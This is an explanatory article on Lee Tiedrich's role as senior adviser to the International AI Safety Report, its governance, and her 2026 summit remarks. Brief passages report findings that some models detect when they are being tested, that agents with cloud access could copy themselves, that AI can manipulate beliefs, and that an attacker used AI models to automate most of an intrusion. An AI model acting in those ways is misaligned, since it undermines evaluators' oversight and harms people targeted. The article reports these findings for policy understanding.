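# Lee Tiedrich as senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report

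## The report and Tiedrich's role in it

Lee Tiedrich is an American technology lawyer who first trained as an electrical engineer. Since 2024 she has been a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a recurring review of the scientific evidence on the most capable AI systems. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that can perform many kinds of task, unlike a spam filter, which does only one. Each edition covers research on what these systems can do, what risks they bring and how far those risks can be reduced.

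The report lists outside experts who advise on it as senior advisers. The chair, writers and government nominees have separate titles. Tiedrich has been a senior adviser from the first publication to the latest.

### Mandate and editions

The series originated at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), 30 nations agreed there to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI, and Britain commissioned Bengio to deliver it. Britain also provided the administrative secretariat from its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests and studies advanced AI. The work of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, inspired the project, as the UK government acknowledged in *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions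 at AI Action Summit*.

The UK government published the report's ground rules on 1 February 2024, before the first edition, in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Contributors must summarise the evidence, stay neutral on policy and make no recommendations. They must also state where experts agree, and explain where and why they disagree.

An interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), followed in May 2024, in time for the AI summit in Seoul. It had 75 contributing experts. The first full report, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), was meant to build on that text and appear in the last quarter of 2024. The writers stopped work on 5 December, but the report was not published until 29 January 2025, ahead of the AI Action Summit in Paris the next month. It had 96 contributing experts, a number the British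 government rounds up to 100.

In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) introduced the key update, a short publication between annual editions, arguing that important changes in AI can happen within months or even weeks. The first update covered capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered technical safeguards and risk management. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) dates them to 15 October and 25 November 2025.

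The second full report, which involved more than 100 experts, came out on 3 February 2026, a couple of weeks before the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). It appears to be the latest publication in the series, since the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), a web page revised on 1 June 2026, still lists only two key updates.

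On 1 July 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a preliminary report that readers could easily mistake for a new edition of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with Maria Ressa, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel is a separate body with a wider remit, including culture, human rights and child safety.

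### Who decides what goes in

Under the 2024 rules, Bengio, as chair, sets the report's scope, chooses the writers and decides the content, including the final wording. The writers draft the text. The writing team for the 2026 edition had more than 30 members, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers and others leading individual chapters.

Governments give their views on the report through the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by the participating countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that does economic and policy research. Despite its similar name, the panel is separate from the senior advisers, who are chosen differently and have different rights. Panel members comment on drafts and, under the 2024 rules, meet at least twice for each report. If they still disagree with a near-final text, they can have this noted in a footnote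 or an appendix. The interim report has a section near the end headed "Differing views".

The secretariat recruits, convenes the panel, compiles its comments and coordinates the edits. Some of its staff work for the British institute and others for Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

The outside reviewers in 2025 included civil society groups, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, and several of the companies whose products the report assesses, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The company reviewers commented, and the writers took account of some of what they said, but the companies could not insist on changes. The British government's position that neither industry nor government had any influence over the content is therefore true only if "influence" means control.

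In its 2024 rules, the UK government wrote that the chair would appoint senior advisers to give the writing group "direction, advice, and support". It promised to publish their names and gave them shared credit as contributors. The rules included little else about the role. They didn't specify how many drafts an adviser reads, how many hours the work takes, or whether each adviser covers a particular subject. They also didn't give advisers the panel's right to record a dissent. An adviser who disliked a paragraph could try to persuade the writers or Bengio, but had no formal recourse if that failed.

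Those rules applied only to the interim report and the first full one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) described the work differently for the second edition. Subject specialists review early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes simultaneously to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The writers and the chair consider the comments and adopt them "where appropriate". This description makes an adviser look more like a journal peer reviewer than a co-author, and it no longer mentions "direction". The work itself may not have changed.

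Tiedrich's listing is evidence that she took part and was willing to have her name on the result, but it doesn't show that she agrees with every claim or what she thinks about, for example, the odds of losing control of an AI system. The interim report, the first full report and the first key update all carry a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of the chair, of any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of the governments behind the project. From the second key update onwards, the disclaimer is softer, saying that the text "does not necessarily represent" those views. In the first full report, the contributors also wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

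Because the chair appoints the senior advisers, an American can serve without the US government's backing. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Commerce Department, was still on the panel as the US nominee in July 2025. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nominating nations, and the United States is not among them. Tiedrich stayed on, as did several other advisers at American universities.

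### Her place on the list

The group of senior advisers grew for the first full report and then shrank by about a quarter. Tiedrich is one of 16 people named in all five publications.

| Publication | Date | Senior advisers | Tiedrich's affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, Bengio | May 2024 | 26 | Duke University |
| First full report, Bengio | 29 January 2025 | 32 | Duke University |
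| First key update, Bengio and colleagues | 15 October 2025 | 23 | University of Maryland/Duke |
| Second key update, Bengio and colleagues | 25 November 2025 | 23 | University of Maryland/Duke |
| Second full report, Bengio and colleagues | 3 February 2026 | 24 | Duke University |

The University of Maryland's *New International AI Safety Update Warns of Rapidly Evolving Risks* confirms that she joined the university in 2025, which explains the change in her listed affiliation late that year. In February 2026 the listing returned to Duke alone, although she had not left Maryland. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Across Borders* listed both a Maryland fellowship and a faculty appointment at Duke's engineering school that same month. The Duke-only listing seems more likely to be an old entry that somebody carried over than a sign of a job change.

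### From Covington to the universities

Tiedrich earned an engineering degree at Duke in 1988 and a law degree at the University of Pennsylvania in 1991, according to Duke University's *Lee J Tiedrich*. She then spent nearly thirty years at Covington & Burling, a large American law firm, where she became a partner and led its global AI initiative, advising organisations on regulation, corporate matters and policy. She is also registered to practise before the US patent office, according to APCO's *Lee Tiedrich*.

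She is now an adjunct professor at Duke, where she has held several posts in law and responsible technology. At the University of Maryland, she is a fellow of the AI institute, a visiting professor in the College of Information and co-director of the Tech Policy Hub. She also founded an advisory firm, Tiedrich Global Strategies.

Her public work has mostly been with bodies that write guidance rather than laws. She was a senior AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that develops methods for measuring and managing the risks of technology. Duke's page still lists her in that post, but Maryland and APCO both describe it as a past role. She belongs to the expert groups of the OECD and of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international initiative with 44 member countries, where she co-chairs one committee on AI and the environment and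 another on intellectual property. The EU's AI Office also appointed her to its working group on codes of practice for AI. She was the lead author of an OECD policy paper, *Intellectual Property Issues in Artificial Intelligence Trained on Scraped Data*, about the legal questions that arise when developers train their systems on material copied from the web. More than 40 countries approved the paper, according to APCO.

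Tiedrich's record is unusual compared with those of the better-known senior advisers. Geoffrey Hinton, who joined the list for the first full report, won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Stuart Russell of Berkeley co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI. Arvind Narayanan is a Princeton computer scientist; Ali (2025) names him among the contributors from the university's centre for information technology policy. Alondra Nelson is a sociologist at the Institute for Advanced Study who ran the White House science office for part of 2022. All four are known mainly for their research. The 2026 edition describes the senior advisers as "leading international researchers", which fits these four better than it fits Tiedrich, who spent most of her career working with clients.

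Someone who has spent decades advising companies can probably tell the report's writers whether a compliance department could apply a safeguard that looks tidy on paper, or whether the text uses "liability" and "standard" as regulators do. Hinton or Russell can tell them whether they have described a training method correctly. Advice on compliance and legal terms matters because most of the report's intended readers are policymakers.

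Tiedrich has described her own usefulness in similar terms. She told The Regulatory Review that technical experts often approach issues differently from legal and policy experts, that even their vocabulary can differ, and that bringing them to a common understanding takes real effort. She said an AI policy must "work in practice" across many organisations to achieve its goals. She was talking about her career in general, however, and credited her engineering background and her time at NIST without offering the safety report as an example.

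Others besides Tiedrich could provide legal expertise. Warren is a government lawyer, and Italy's nominee to the panel, Andrea Monti, has the title of legal expert in the prime minister's office.

### What her contribution was

None of the five publications credits any passage or suggestion to an individual adviser, including Tiedrich and Hinton. This follows from the 2024 rules, under which contributors share the credit.

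Tiedrich may have shaped the section on privacy risks and the one on copyright infringement, which appear in both the interim report and the first full report. She led the OECD's paper on scraped data, which bears directly on copyright and touches on privacy, so it would be strange if nobody had asked her about those sections. But the paper shows only that she was qualified to comment, and she wasn't the only qualified person the writers could consult. In the interim report, the secretariat separately thanked Pamela Samuelson, a prominent scholar of copyright law at Berkeley who was not a senior adviser. The writers also had their own sources and views, and could turn down advice from anyone.

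The 2026 edition further weakens the inference that Tiedrich advised mainly on data and copyright. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. They dropped privacy, copyright, bias and environmental impacts. Tiedrich has written or chaired committees on three of those four subjects, yet she remained on the list of senior advisers. Either she was never mainly a specialist adviser on data and copyright, or her role changed when the scope did. The published material doesn't show which.

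Other people's descriptions give little detail about Tiedrich's role. The University of Maryland put her among the experts "guiding this critical work" and wrote in a subheading that she "helps lead global efforts" on AI risk. The university was describing its own professor, and its article did not identify anything in the first key update that came from her.

In the interview on 11 February 2026, The Regulatory Review asked Tiedrich, as one of the participating experts, to describe how the report came about. Her answer was accurate on the whole and almost entirely about the institutional arrangements. She said that participants at the 2023 summit recognised that frontier AI was developing fast and that its risks were poorly understood, so the 30 nations agreed to produce an independent and inclusive report. Britain commissioned it, Bengio chairs it, and it has a writing team and an expert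 panel. About her own part she said only, "I am a senior adviser, along with Nobel Prize winner Geoffrey Hinton and others." She did not mention reading drafts or requesting changes.

She also dated the interim report to July 2024. The title page gives May, as does the British government, which says the report was presented at the Seoul summit. The error doesn't affect anything else she said. She ended her answer by saying she would be on a panel at the summit in India to launch the new edition.

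## What Tiedrich says about the findings

Bengio and colleagues organised the first full report around three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. They sorted the risks into three groups. Malicious use is deliberate harm, such as fraud with a cloned voice. Malfunctions are unintended failures, from an invented citation to a system that is no longer under human control. Systemic risks, such as job losses, arise when very large numbers of people and firms use AI at once. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept the same questions and groups in the second edition.

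Most of Tiedrich's recorded remarks on particular findings date from February 2026, a year after the first full report was presented in Paris. The October 2025 key update warned of growing cyber and biosecurity risks, and the University of Maryland article about it named her but did not quote her.

Besides her interview with The Regulatory Review, the main sources are two sessions at the New Delhi summit on 20 February. In the morning she moderated a panel on the report with Bengio, Alondra Nelson, Singapore's digital minister Josephine Teo, and Adam Beaumont, who directs Britain's AI Security Institute. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). In the evening she was a panellist in a session on spreading AI's benefits more evenly, which is transcribed in Digital Watch's *Welfare for All Ensuring Equitable AI in the Worlds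 Democracies* (2026). Both transcripts appear to be automatically generated (they spell her name "Tedrick"), so some words may be wrong. Most of what she said in the morning was questions to the panel, which are weak evidence of her own views.

### General-purpose and narrow AI

In the interview, Tiedrich used the report's definition of general-purpose AI, which is AI that can perform a range of tasks across different subject areas. Her examples were chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, the image generator Stable Diffusion, the video generator Sora, and AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. She contrasted these with narrow AI, which serves one domain or function, such as fraud detectors, résumé screeners, spam filters and grammar checkers like Grammarly.

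AlphaFold, from the first list, works only in biology, but Bengio and colleagues also count it as general-purpose. They do so because researchers can adapt a model that predicts protein structure to other jobs, such as predicting how proteins interact or where a small molecule will bind to a protein. On this reading, a system must perform many tasks to qualify, but they can all be in one subject. Tiedrich called AlphaFold a "sector specific" application that performs many functions. That description fits the report's classification better than her phrase about different subject areas.

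Tiedrich classifies her examples of narrow AI by what they do for the customer. That is difficult for single-purpose products built on general-purpose models, as many customer service chatbots are. A résumé screener built this way would do one job for its buyer but still inherit the underlying model's faults, including its tendency to make things up. Tiedrich did not discuss this case.

She also pointed out that the EU's AI Act places duties on all general-purpose AI, and extra duties on systems that pose "systemic risk". In the Act, that phrase refers to large-scale harm from general-purpose models, while Bengio and colleagues use it to mean the effects of widespread AI use across society.

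### AI agents

An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser and a memory, that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. According to Bengio and colleagues, by late 2025 agents could complete software tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, with an 80% success rate, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The length of tasks they could complete had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. They still failed for trivial reasons, and a pop-up advertisement could prevent them from finishing a task.

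The same skills help attackers. In a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues knew of no real-world attack that AI had carried out from start to finish.

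On the panel, Tiedrich asked Bengio what had changed most between 2025 and 2026, and Bengio chose agents. He said that people read a chatbot's suggestion and decide what to do with it, whereas an agent may work for hours or days with the user's credentials and internet access. He was also worried about what happens when agents start interacting with one another, which researchers have barely studied.

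Tiedrich responded that the press attention to agents showed the need for more AI literacy, "so people understand what these agents can and cannot do". She did not say who should teach this or how. Beaumont later gave an example that supports her view, saying that people had been willing to give up their keys and passwords for the enjoyment of letting an agent act for them. Someone who understood what an agent can do with a password might hesitate. But literacy helps much less when someone is harmed by another person's agent, and it doesn't address Bengio's worry about agents interacting.

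Later in the session, Tiedrich made her best-known remark on the subject, saying of the risks under discussion, "Especially with agents, they're here today." She added that the risks would continue to increase. She was agreeing with Nelson about a broad set of risks, including manipulation, loss of autonomy and anxiety about jobs, and was not claiming that agents were already escaping human control. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss-of-control scenario, though those systems were improving in relevant areas.

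The 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025, and AI models had become better at hacking by the time of the panel. Beaumont said that models had developed rapidly in cybersecurity "even in the last few weeks and months", though his institute was not yet seeing fully autonomous operations.

### Jagged performance

Bengio and colleagues describe AI capabilities as "jagged", meaning that a system can excel at hard tasks and fail at easier ones. In July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Yet leading systems struggled to count the objects in a picture. One system finished in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high school students and then solved none of the challenges in a professional one. Performance also varied by culture. In one study, models correctly answered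 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia.

Models can be jagged, meaning good at some tasks and bad at others. On the panel, Tiedrich asked Bengio whether evaluators should "be thinking about things differently" as a result, but she did not offer an answer.

Bengio's answer was yes. He wanted evaluators to assess risk separately for each ability, and to consider a system's goals as well as its abilities. He also wanted the public and the media to give up the idea of an "AGI moment", a single point at which AI reaches human level, because a system could be weak in most respects and already dangerous in one. An average score would hide this, since a model that failed nine tests out of ten would look harmless even if the tenth measured how well it could help someone make a biological weapon. Averages also mislead business buyers, who need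 to know whether a system can do a particular job.

Testing one ability at a time still has limits. Bengio and colleagues note that results depend heavily on the prompt and the examples, so evaluators can rarely prove that a system is unable to do something dangerous. Outside researchers have reportedly added software around some models and got stronger hacking performance than pre-release tests had shown. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests does not reliably predict performance in real use. Some models have already seen the test questions in their training data, and others can detect when they are being tested.

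In the evening session, Tiedrich came closer to taking a position of her own, though only on languages and cultures, not on jaggedness in general. She argued that evaluation measures should work across borders but that people must also be able to adapt them to local languages and norms. That seems right given the figures for the United States and Ethiopia, because a model that passes a test in English may still do badly for users elsewhere.

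### Risks beyond catastrophe

Much of the public argument about AI safety is about catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic or humans losing control of AI. On the morning panel, Tiedrich told Nelson that the report was "intentionally broader" and asked whether that was a good scope. Tiedrich seemed to think it was, since she also asked about the benefits of broadening it.

Nelson said that this breadth was why she had stayed involved. She argued that people who rank the risks one by one miss how they compound. The same society faces, all at once, AI systems that manipulate people, workers who fear for their livelihoods, and users who hand over more of their decisions. Together these pressures weaken social cohesion and, with it, democracy. She compared the situation to speeding in a car without seatbelts. She also said that a medical system that gives a wrong diagnosis is, in some ways,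 as important to think about as a biological risk.

Tiedrich replied, "I would agree, too," her clearest personal endorsement of any part of the report's design. She then immediately made her remark about risks that are here today.

Bengio also agreed, and added that systemic risks could become catastrophic too, though more slowly, because so many people will use these systems and the social effects are hard to predict. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week when the 2026 edition came out.

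The evidence that Nelson's risks are already here is stronger for some than for others. On manipulation, Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which people shifted their beliefs about trivia answers by 17 percentage points after talking to an AI system, against 9 points after talking to another person. They found that manipulation with AI has been documented outside the laboratory but is not yet widespread. On jobs, they found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. On autonomy, they found early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking.

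The compounding of these risks is harder to establish. Bengio and colleagues assess them in separate sections, and Nelson said the combined effect emerges "if you take all of the chapters together". That reading is plausible, but evidence about each risk separately can't show how much worse they become in combination.

Nelson and Tiedrich also praised the breadth of an edition that had just dropped privacy, copyright, bias and environmental impacts. Neither mentioned these cuts on the panel. The cuts are a loss for anyone who thinks that harms compound, because bias and surveillance presumably damage social cohesion as well.

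In the evening, Tiedrich said that people should think about AI's benefits as well as its harms, and suggested that AI might help achieve some of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

### Everyday harms and American law

The Regulatory Review asked Tiedrich how far existing American law could deal with scams, child sexual abuse material, privacy violations and non-consensual intimate imagery. The question fits the 2025 report better than the new edition, published eight days earlier, which dropped privacy but kept the other three.

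Bengio and colleagues describe executives who authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters, and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to fraudsters who sounded like relatives. In one study, listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made non-consensual intimate images of them. One study estimated that 96% of deepfake videos, which put a real person's likeness into fake footage, are pornographic. Most "nudify" apps explicitly target women.

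Tiedrich said that the United States has no broad federal law on privacy or AI. But it criminalises child sexual abuse material and has a few narrower AI laws, including the Take It Down Act, which addresses non-consensual intimate imagery. Where no such law applies, she said, injured parties can try state laws, or federal laws that are not specific to AI, such as those against discrimination. She named no law on scams, so scam victims would presumably rely on these laws too.

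Her other example of uncertainty was copyright. American law allows some unlicensed copying as "fair use", and pending lawsuits concern whether that covers developers who scrape other people's data to train AI models. She said that some courts had ruled but uncertainty remained. She noted that views differ on whether policymakers should clarify the law, but did not give her own.

Tiedrich said that differences between state laws make it harder for people to enforce their rights across jurisdictions, as when a victim and a fraudster live in different states. She said the differences also make compliance more complex and expensive for companies, and gave this as a motive for the executive branch's efforts to limit state AI regulation. She did not say whether she supported those efforts. They would make compliance easier, but they could leave victims worse off unless Congress replaced the state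 laws, because state law is one of the two fallbacks she described.

Asked how effectively the law could address these risks, Tiedrich talked mostly about which laws exist. The report's evidence suggests that enforcement may be the bigger obstacle. Investigators struggle to trace AI-generated content to the person who made it, especially if that person used an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run privately. A law against intimate deepfakes is therefore of limited use to a victim who can't find out who made the image. Victims of fraud often stay silent out of embarrassment.

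### The evidence gap

Underreporting also leaves researchers short of data. Much of what they know about AI-enabled crime comes from databases of individual incidents, which can show that a harm occurs but not how common it is. This is part of the evidence gap, the problem that AI and its risks change faster than researchers can study them.

Tiedrich spoke about the gap twice on 20 February. As moderator, she introduced a question to Beaumont by saying that the report emphasised the gap and that "it's hard to do longitudinal studies in a very short period of time". That evening, as a panellist, she called the gap one of the report's key takeaways. She said evaluation and evidence had progressed a lot over the past year, but there was "still a long way to go".

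Some of the most important questions about AI require longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over months or years. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of increased loneliness. To learn whether the apps make people lonely or attract people who are already lonely, researchers have to follow the same users over time rather than survey them once.

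The technology is difficult to study because it changes during the research. If the length of task that agents can handle doubles every seven months, it grows about elevenfold during a two-year study, before anyone has analysed or published the results. Even short studies can become outdated quickly. One found that AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although they believed it was making them faster. That was a valuable result about the tools those programmers used, but it may have little bearing on newer ones.

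Tiedrich asked Beaumont how the AI safety institutes could help to fill the gap. His answer, the start of which is missing from Digital Watch's transcript, was mainly about better testing. He said evaluators should be clear about what they are trying to measure and open about what remains uncertain. This advice is sensible, but following it would not shorten a two-year study. Nelson had said earlier that the report's team was getting closer to providing updates in real time. Those updates bring finished research to policymakers sooner, but they can't speed up the research itself.

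## Assessing evidence without recommending policy

The 2026 International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, in keeping with the rule set in 2024. Tiedrich raised this on the New Delhi panel when she first turned to Nelson. According to Digital Watch's transcript, she said that the report is there to inform policymakers and the wider community, and "intentionally" does not take "the next step of advising policymakers on what to do". She then asked Nelson about "drawing that line" and about what should come next. Tiedrich described the choice accurately but did not say whether she agreed with it.

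### Assessment, options and recommendation

A scientific assessment sets out what researchers know about a question, how strong the evidence is and where experts disagree. A set of policy options describes several things a government could do, including taking no action, and the probable consequences of each. Recommending one of those options requires deciding how much each consequence matters, which evidence alone can't settle.

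Bengio and colleagues assess that AI agents acting with little human oversight pose heightened risks because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm. How severe the harm could be also depends on how critical the surrounding system is, what the agent can reach, and what it has permission to do, such as running code or moving money. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself to new machines, which a customer service chatbot lacks. These assessments describe the risks without recommending how a government should respond.

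Suppose the government is worried about AI agents in its power grid. It could leave the matter to the grid's operators, require a person to approve certain actions, or ban agents from the grid. An options paper would estimate the harm each choice would prevent and its drawbacks. Leaving it to the operators keeps all the benefits, but the public then depends on safeguards that may fail. Human approval slows the agent down and helps only if the person checks the actions properly, which is doubtful because people tend to trust AI output without enough scrutiny. A ban removes the risk from agents, but also any help they might have given in preventing blackouts.

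"Governments should require human approval" is a recommendation. Two governments could agree on all the estimates and still disagree about it if one has weekly blackouts and would accept more risk to reduce them.

The 2026 edition partly sets out policy options in its passages on "challenges for policymakers". The passage on loss of control identifies one decision, which is whether to have rules on the access and permissions that AI systems get. Bengio and colleagues write that restricting AI in critical environments may reduce its benefits, while allowing it widely may increase risk if the safeguards prove inadequate. But they don't describe particular rules or estimate how large either effect would be.

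### The case for neutrality

Nobody on the panel made the whole argument for stopping at assessment, but Bengio, Nelson and others have supplied its premises at different times.

One premise of this approach is that governments want different things. Nelson told Tiedrich that it isn't the report's job to direct states, because they will have many different policies and concerns. Bengio said later in the session that policymaking always involves a tension between values, objectives and interests, and that scientists "shouldn't make those choices". The premise is hard to dispute for a report whose advisory panel includes nominees of China, France, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine.

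The argument also depends on facts being easier to agree on than policy. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told another New Delhi session that people often disagree about solutions because they lack a common understanding of the problem, according to Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026). China Daily reported that Stephen Clare, one of the lead writers of the International AI Safety Report, said that understanding the situation better should be a priority whatever one's view on policy.

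The best evidence for this premise comes from the UN's scientific panel on AI, which works under a similar rule. Its co-chair Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, said at the July 2026 launch of its preliminary report that 40 experts from 37 countries had looked at the same evidence and "arrived at the same place", according to an automatic transcript published by the UN. Ressa also said that, to reach agreement, such a group builds towards the centre and publishes the minimum that everyone accepts. Some warnings that later prove right will presumably be left out. Bengio conceded at Smith's session that AI scientists, perhaps unlike climate scientists, don't always agree on what to expect or even on how to read the existing research.

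The last premise is that a body loses trust when it makes recommendations. At the UN briefing, Bengio said that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence. He said that truth and preferences are different kinds of object, and that mixing them distorts the truth. Ressa said that the panel's report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it avoided prescription. They were defending the UN panel, but Bengio also chairs the safety report, and his reasoning applies equally to both.

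His example, the political wrangling over the IPCC's executive summary, was weaker than his reasoning, because the IPCC doesn't recommend policies either. The wrangling happens because governments approve the summary line by line. The safety report avoids that problem because Bengio has the final say on its wording, and he would still have it if the report made recommendations.

A reporter from the news agency AFP challenged Bengio, saying that thirty years ago the IPCC had also concentrated on describing the science, "and it didn't work", and that many of its experts had since started telling governments what to do. Bengio answered that the UN had divided the work between the panel, which supplies evidence, and a separate forum of member states, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which discusses policy. The safety report has no equivalent forum, but it does have a series of summits, each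 with a new host and theme.

Bengio added that scientists could still argue for policies outside the panel, as he and Ressa both do. He had done so at the launch of the 2026 safety report, when he said that slow progress on managing risks meant it was up to policymakers to act. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he was speaking as a researcher and not as chair when he then said that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest. Readers may not separate the two roles as clearly as he does.

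Assessing evidence without recommending policy is hard even for people who believe in doing so. Ressa told reporters several times that the UN panel does not prescribe policy, and admitted that this "may sound like a cop-out". But she then attributed a recommendation to its report, which she said was "very firm" that the most urgent change in governance was to stop concentrating on individual pieces of content and regulate the systems that manipulate people.

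### Replies from the New Delhi panel

Nelson defended the line that Tiedrich had asked her about. She said the report gives the world a "ground truth" about AI's risks at a time when much of the available information comes from journalism and there is a lot of hype. She also liked the report's "nods to policy".

She went well beyond the report in saying what should come next. "I think we all know what needs to be done," she said. She hoped the evidence would give politicians "stronger political spines" and more will to make hard decisions, and she called guardrails and some kind of regulatory regime the next step. If she is right that political will is the main thing missing, another careful assessment won't do much to create it. She said evidence helps policymakers make strong arguments, which seems true of those who already want to act.

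It is less clear that everybody knows what to do. Bengio and colleagues write that it is still hard to say when a model becomes likely enough to undermine human control to justify mandatory measures. Even a government willing to act would have to guess where to set that threshold.

On the panel, Bengio said that scientists writing something official should claim only what they are totally sure of, especially if policymakers are going to use it. Since everyone is biased, himself included, he said it takes a group to catch the claims that go too far. Scientists can meet this standard and still report on emerging risks, where the evidence is thin, because they can be sure that there are signs of a danger without being sure of the danger itself. Bengio made much the same point that evening when he argued that policymakers need to pay attention to clues about a potentially catastrophic risk even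 without proof.

He called the ban on recommendations "a great mandate", and also proposed a step between the report and the political decisions. Scientists, economists and social scientists could set out reasonable policy options, including doing nothing, and the expected consequences of each. Politicians would still make the choice, but they would know more about the options.

A list of policy options and their likely consequences would supply what the "challenges for policymakers" passages lack. But whoever writes the list has some influence over which option policymakers choose. A paper on agents in power grids that left out a ban, or offered only different kinds of ban, would steer its readers while looking neutral. Forecasting the effects of a policy is also harder than summarising published studies. Bengio said at the UN briefing that economists typically reach different conclusions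 about AI and jobs because they picture different futures for the technology, and the same problem would affect almost any option on the list. The writers could describe the consequences of each option under several scenarios. The 2026 edition already uses four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration.

Beaumont suggested smaller joint funding programmes in which researchers and policymakers work through options together. By July, Ressa was saying that the UN panel gives governments "the evidence and the options", so the panel may be adopting part of Bengio's idea.

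### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris summit of February 2025 should have been a good test of whether neutrality wins influence. The first full report had come out less than two weeks earlier, with praise from ministers. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said in the UK government's press release that the report would give decision-makers the evidence they needed. Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, said that it provided the evidence base to shape AI responsibly and that the work must continue in the long term.

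After France held the summit, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025) that the report's discussion ended up in "a back room", while presentations on security threats and companies' safety plans took place in hotels around the city. RUSI, a British defence think tank, published the commentary without adopting its views. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said he was not there to talk about AI safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh was a disappointed supporter who had wanted the summit to continue the work begun at Bletchley, and he later served as an informal reviewer of the report's 2026 edition. But his account of the change in priorities matches Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), which traces the summits' move from safety to "action" and then to spreading the technology.

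The praise for the report is compatible with its place in the back room. Because it made no recommendations, Chappaz could endorse it without committing to anything, while her government built a summit around investment. But recommendations would hardly have helped. Ó hÉigeartaigh blamed a political realignment, not the report's design, and hosts who didn't want to discuss the risks would have been even less willing to discuss rules.

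The 2026 edition had forewords by British and Indian ministers and got a better slot. Bengio presented it in New Delhi, at a summit that Brookings called "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". On Tiedrich's panel, the Singaporean politician Josephine Teo said that almost every policymaker she meets is upset about harmful AI-generated images, because constituents complain about them. She also said that her colleagues may lose interest if the conversation feels too theoretical, which can happen even when a report is neutral.

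### The American refusal

The United States did not back the 2026 edition. Bengio confirmed this when it launched, saying the US had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. He added that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better". The Commerce Department, which had been involved in the 2025 edition, gave no explanation. The US may have objected to something in the text, or it may have been pulling out of international commitments, as it did in January 2026 when it left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization.

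There is some support for the second explanation. In September 2025 the US opposed all multilateral initiatives on AI governance at a UN Security Council debate, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that the US "totally" rejects global governance of AI. Yet the US signed the summit's Delhi Declaration, which refers to voluntary and non-binding frameworks. A government willing to sign that declaration has no obvious objection in principle to a report that contains no policy recommendations. The report's contents may therefore have mattered, or the US may have signed the declaration to help sell American chips and models to India, which Kratsios was also there to promote.

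Whatever the reason, neutrality did not keep the support of the United States, where Ressa's argument for it most needed to work. It may have helped keep the support of others, including China, but there is no version of the report with recommendations to compare it with.

### Traces in law

The clearest signs of influence are in legislation. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2026 discussion at a forum on international AI cooperation. Participants discussed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, whose provisions on public incident reporting cover four categories of risk and draw on both the International AI Safety Report and the state's own report on frontier AI. They also noted that the safety report's three groups of risks (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law and are prompting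 work in China to track those risks.

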